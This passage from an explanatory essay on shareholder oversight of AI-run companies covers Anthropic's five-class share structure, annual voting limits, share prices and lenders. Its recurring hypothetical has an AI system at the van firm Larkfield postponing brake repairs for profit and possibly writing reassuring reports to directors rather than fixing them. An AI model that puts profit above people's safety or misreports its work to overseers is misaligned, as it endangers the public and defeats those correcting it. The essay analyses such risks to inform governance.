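Larkfield's shareholders might have enough votes if the company had one class of stock, as NVIDIA does. Under Meta's structure, they would have to persuade the controlling founder, who could order the brake repairs immediately even if the other shareholders preferred the extra profit. A founder's control can therefore lead to better or worse decisions than ordinary shareholders would make, but those shareholders are not disciplining the company in either case.

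### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026 with a more elaborate structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
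| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on most matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

The founders of Anthropic control it through a single Class F share, which holds 50.1% of the vote and can't be diluted by issuing more stock. Like Classes E and T, Class F carries no right to profits. The founders would keep control even if they gave away 98% of their own shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At Meta, Zuckerberg would lose his voting majority if he kept less than about an eleventh of the company.

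Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They gain influence in two situations. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, it follows the split among Class A votes, a form of mirror voting. The share also disappears if the founders' holding company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

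The trust is supposed to provide a different kind of check. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly and the interests of other people its conduct affects. The trustees could therefore object to a profitable but harmful decision that ordinary shareholders might accept. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The structure is too new for anyone to know how it would work in a serious dispute.

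Weak voting rights did not put investors off. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83 each, and investors ordered about $500 billion of them, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO as Nvidia scandal rattles AI stocks* (2026). The orders may exaggerate demand, since investors often request more shares than they expect to get. Investors might have paid more for shares with stronger votes. But past returns give them some reason to accept weak ones. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that went public with dual-class stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that unequal votes improve performance, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist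 on them.

OpenAI remains private. It has delayed its public offering, probably until 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*). Savers in index funds may own a little of OpenAI through listed companies that have invested in it, but they have no OpenAI shares to vote. Its private investors may have negotiated other rights.

These companies develop AI and are not known to be run by AI the way Larkfield is, but they are plausible early candidates. Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to improve AI.

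### Agreeing on a remedy and carrying it out

Suppose Larkfield's shareholders do learn about the brakes. Those with 35% of the votes want new directors, those with 30% want human approval of safety repairs, and those with 20% want a different AI system. Although shareholders with 85% of the votes want a change, all three proposals fail if each group supports only its own. Shareholders could avoid this by electing new directors and letting them choose, but someone would have to nominate the candidates and pay for a campaign.

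Shareholders usually can't order the repairs, because their proposals are mostly advisory and a company may exclude proposals about ordinary business. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the board decides whether and how to use AI. It argues that directors' duty to act in the company's best interests is flexible enough to cover AI, even though it is rarely enforced. A shareholder who sued Larkfield's directors while profits were rising would probably struggle to show that they had breached this duty.

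Once a board decides to act, an AI-run company might be easier to correct than one run by people. Directors could change the repair rules at every depot with one instruction, while a company run by people might take months to retrain its managers. The system's records might also let an auditor check every repair.

But the directors need to know whether the instruction worked. If they rely on reports drafted by Larkfield's own AI systems, they have the same problem the investors had at the start, so they need mechanics or outside auditors who can inspect the vans. And if Larkfield has dismissed the people who used to schedule repairs, it can't quickly switch the system off. There is no evidence yet on which of these effects would matter more.

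### An annual vote and continuous decisions

Larkfield's repair system makes 2,000 scheduling decisions a day. Suppose the company follows NVIDIA's calendar, under which nominations for directors close on March 26, 2027. If the delays begin on April 1, shareholders who find out immediately can vote against the existing directors in June, but they are too late to nominate replacements. If the meeting after that is on June 24, 2028, the system will have made about 900,000 more decisions before shareholders can elect anyone new.

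Votes on executive pay can come even less often. Meta's shareholders next vote on pay in 2028. Alphabet's must wait until 2029, even though an estimated 59% of outside votes did not support the company's pay plan in 2026.

Shareholders aren't expected to review the daily decisions of companies run by people. They elect directors, who can step in at any time. Voting once a year is therefore a more serious weakness at Larkfield only if its directors can't keep up with the AI systems either. In that case, electing new directors wouldn't help, because they wouldn't understand the company's decisions any better.

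More frequent votes would be a poor solution, since stewardship teams already struggle with one ballot a year. Larkfield's board could instead set limits in advance, such as a maximum delay for any brake repair, and have the system stop and alert a person when it reaches a limit. Shareholders could then judge the directors on whether they had set sensible limits and tested them. An annual vote would be better suited to this task, but the limits would cover only dangers the directors had foreseen.

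### What share prices and lenders could do

Investors can also discipline a company by selling its shares. If they learn about Larkfield's brakes and expect lawsuits, they can sell the same day, without winning a majority or agreeing on a remedy. The falling price would put pressure on executives who own stock. But until investors learn of the danger, Larkfield's extra profit will probably raise the price. Even if the price falls, the company cannot tell from the price what to fix. If the directors have told their AI systems to support the share price, the systems might repair the brakes or just write more reassuring reports.

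Lenders may be more cautious than shareholders. They receive fixed interest, so they gain nothing from the extra $100 million, but they could lose their money if lawsuits ruined the company. They can require information or safety checks as a condition of a loan, and they don't have to wait for an annual meeting to enforce them.

Lenders' influence depends on how much the company needs to borrow. Suppose Larkfield owes $5 billion and its lenders raise the interest rate by one percentage point. That costs the company $50 million a year, only half of what it gains by postponing repairs. It would be much more serious if they refused to renew the loans. But very profitable companies can often do without lenders. Alphabet's operations produced $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, more than it spent on capital investment, dividends and share buybacks combined.

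Fast-growing AI developers need outside money more. Mowshowitz estimates that before its public offering, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Revenue will cover some of that, but whoever finances the rest could set conditions that public shareholders can't impose by voting.
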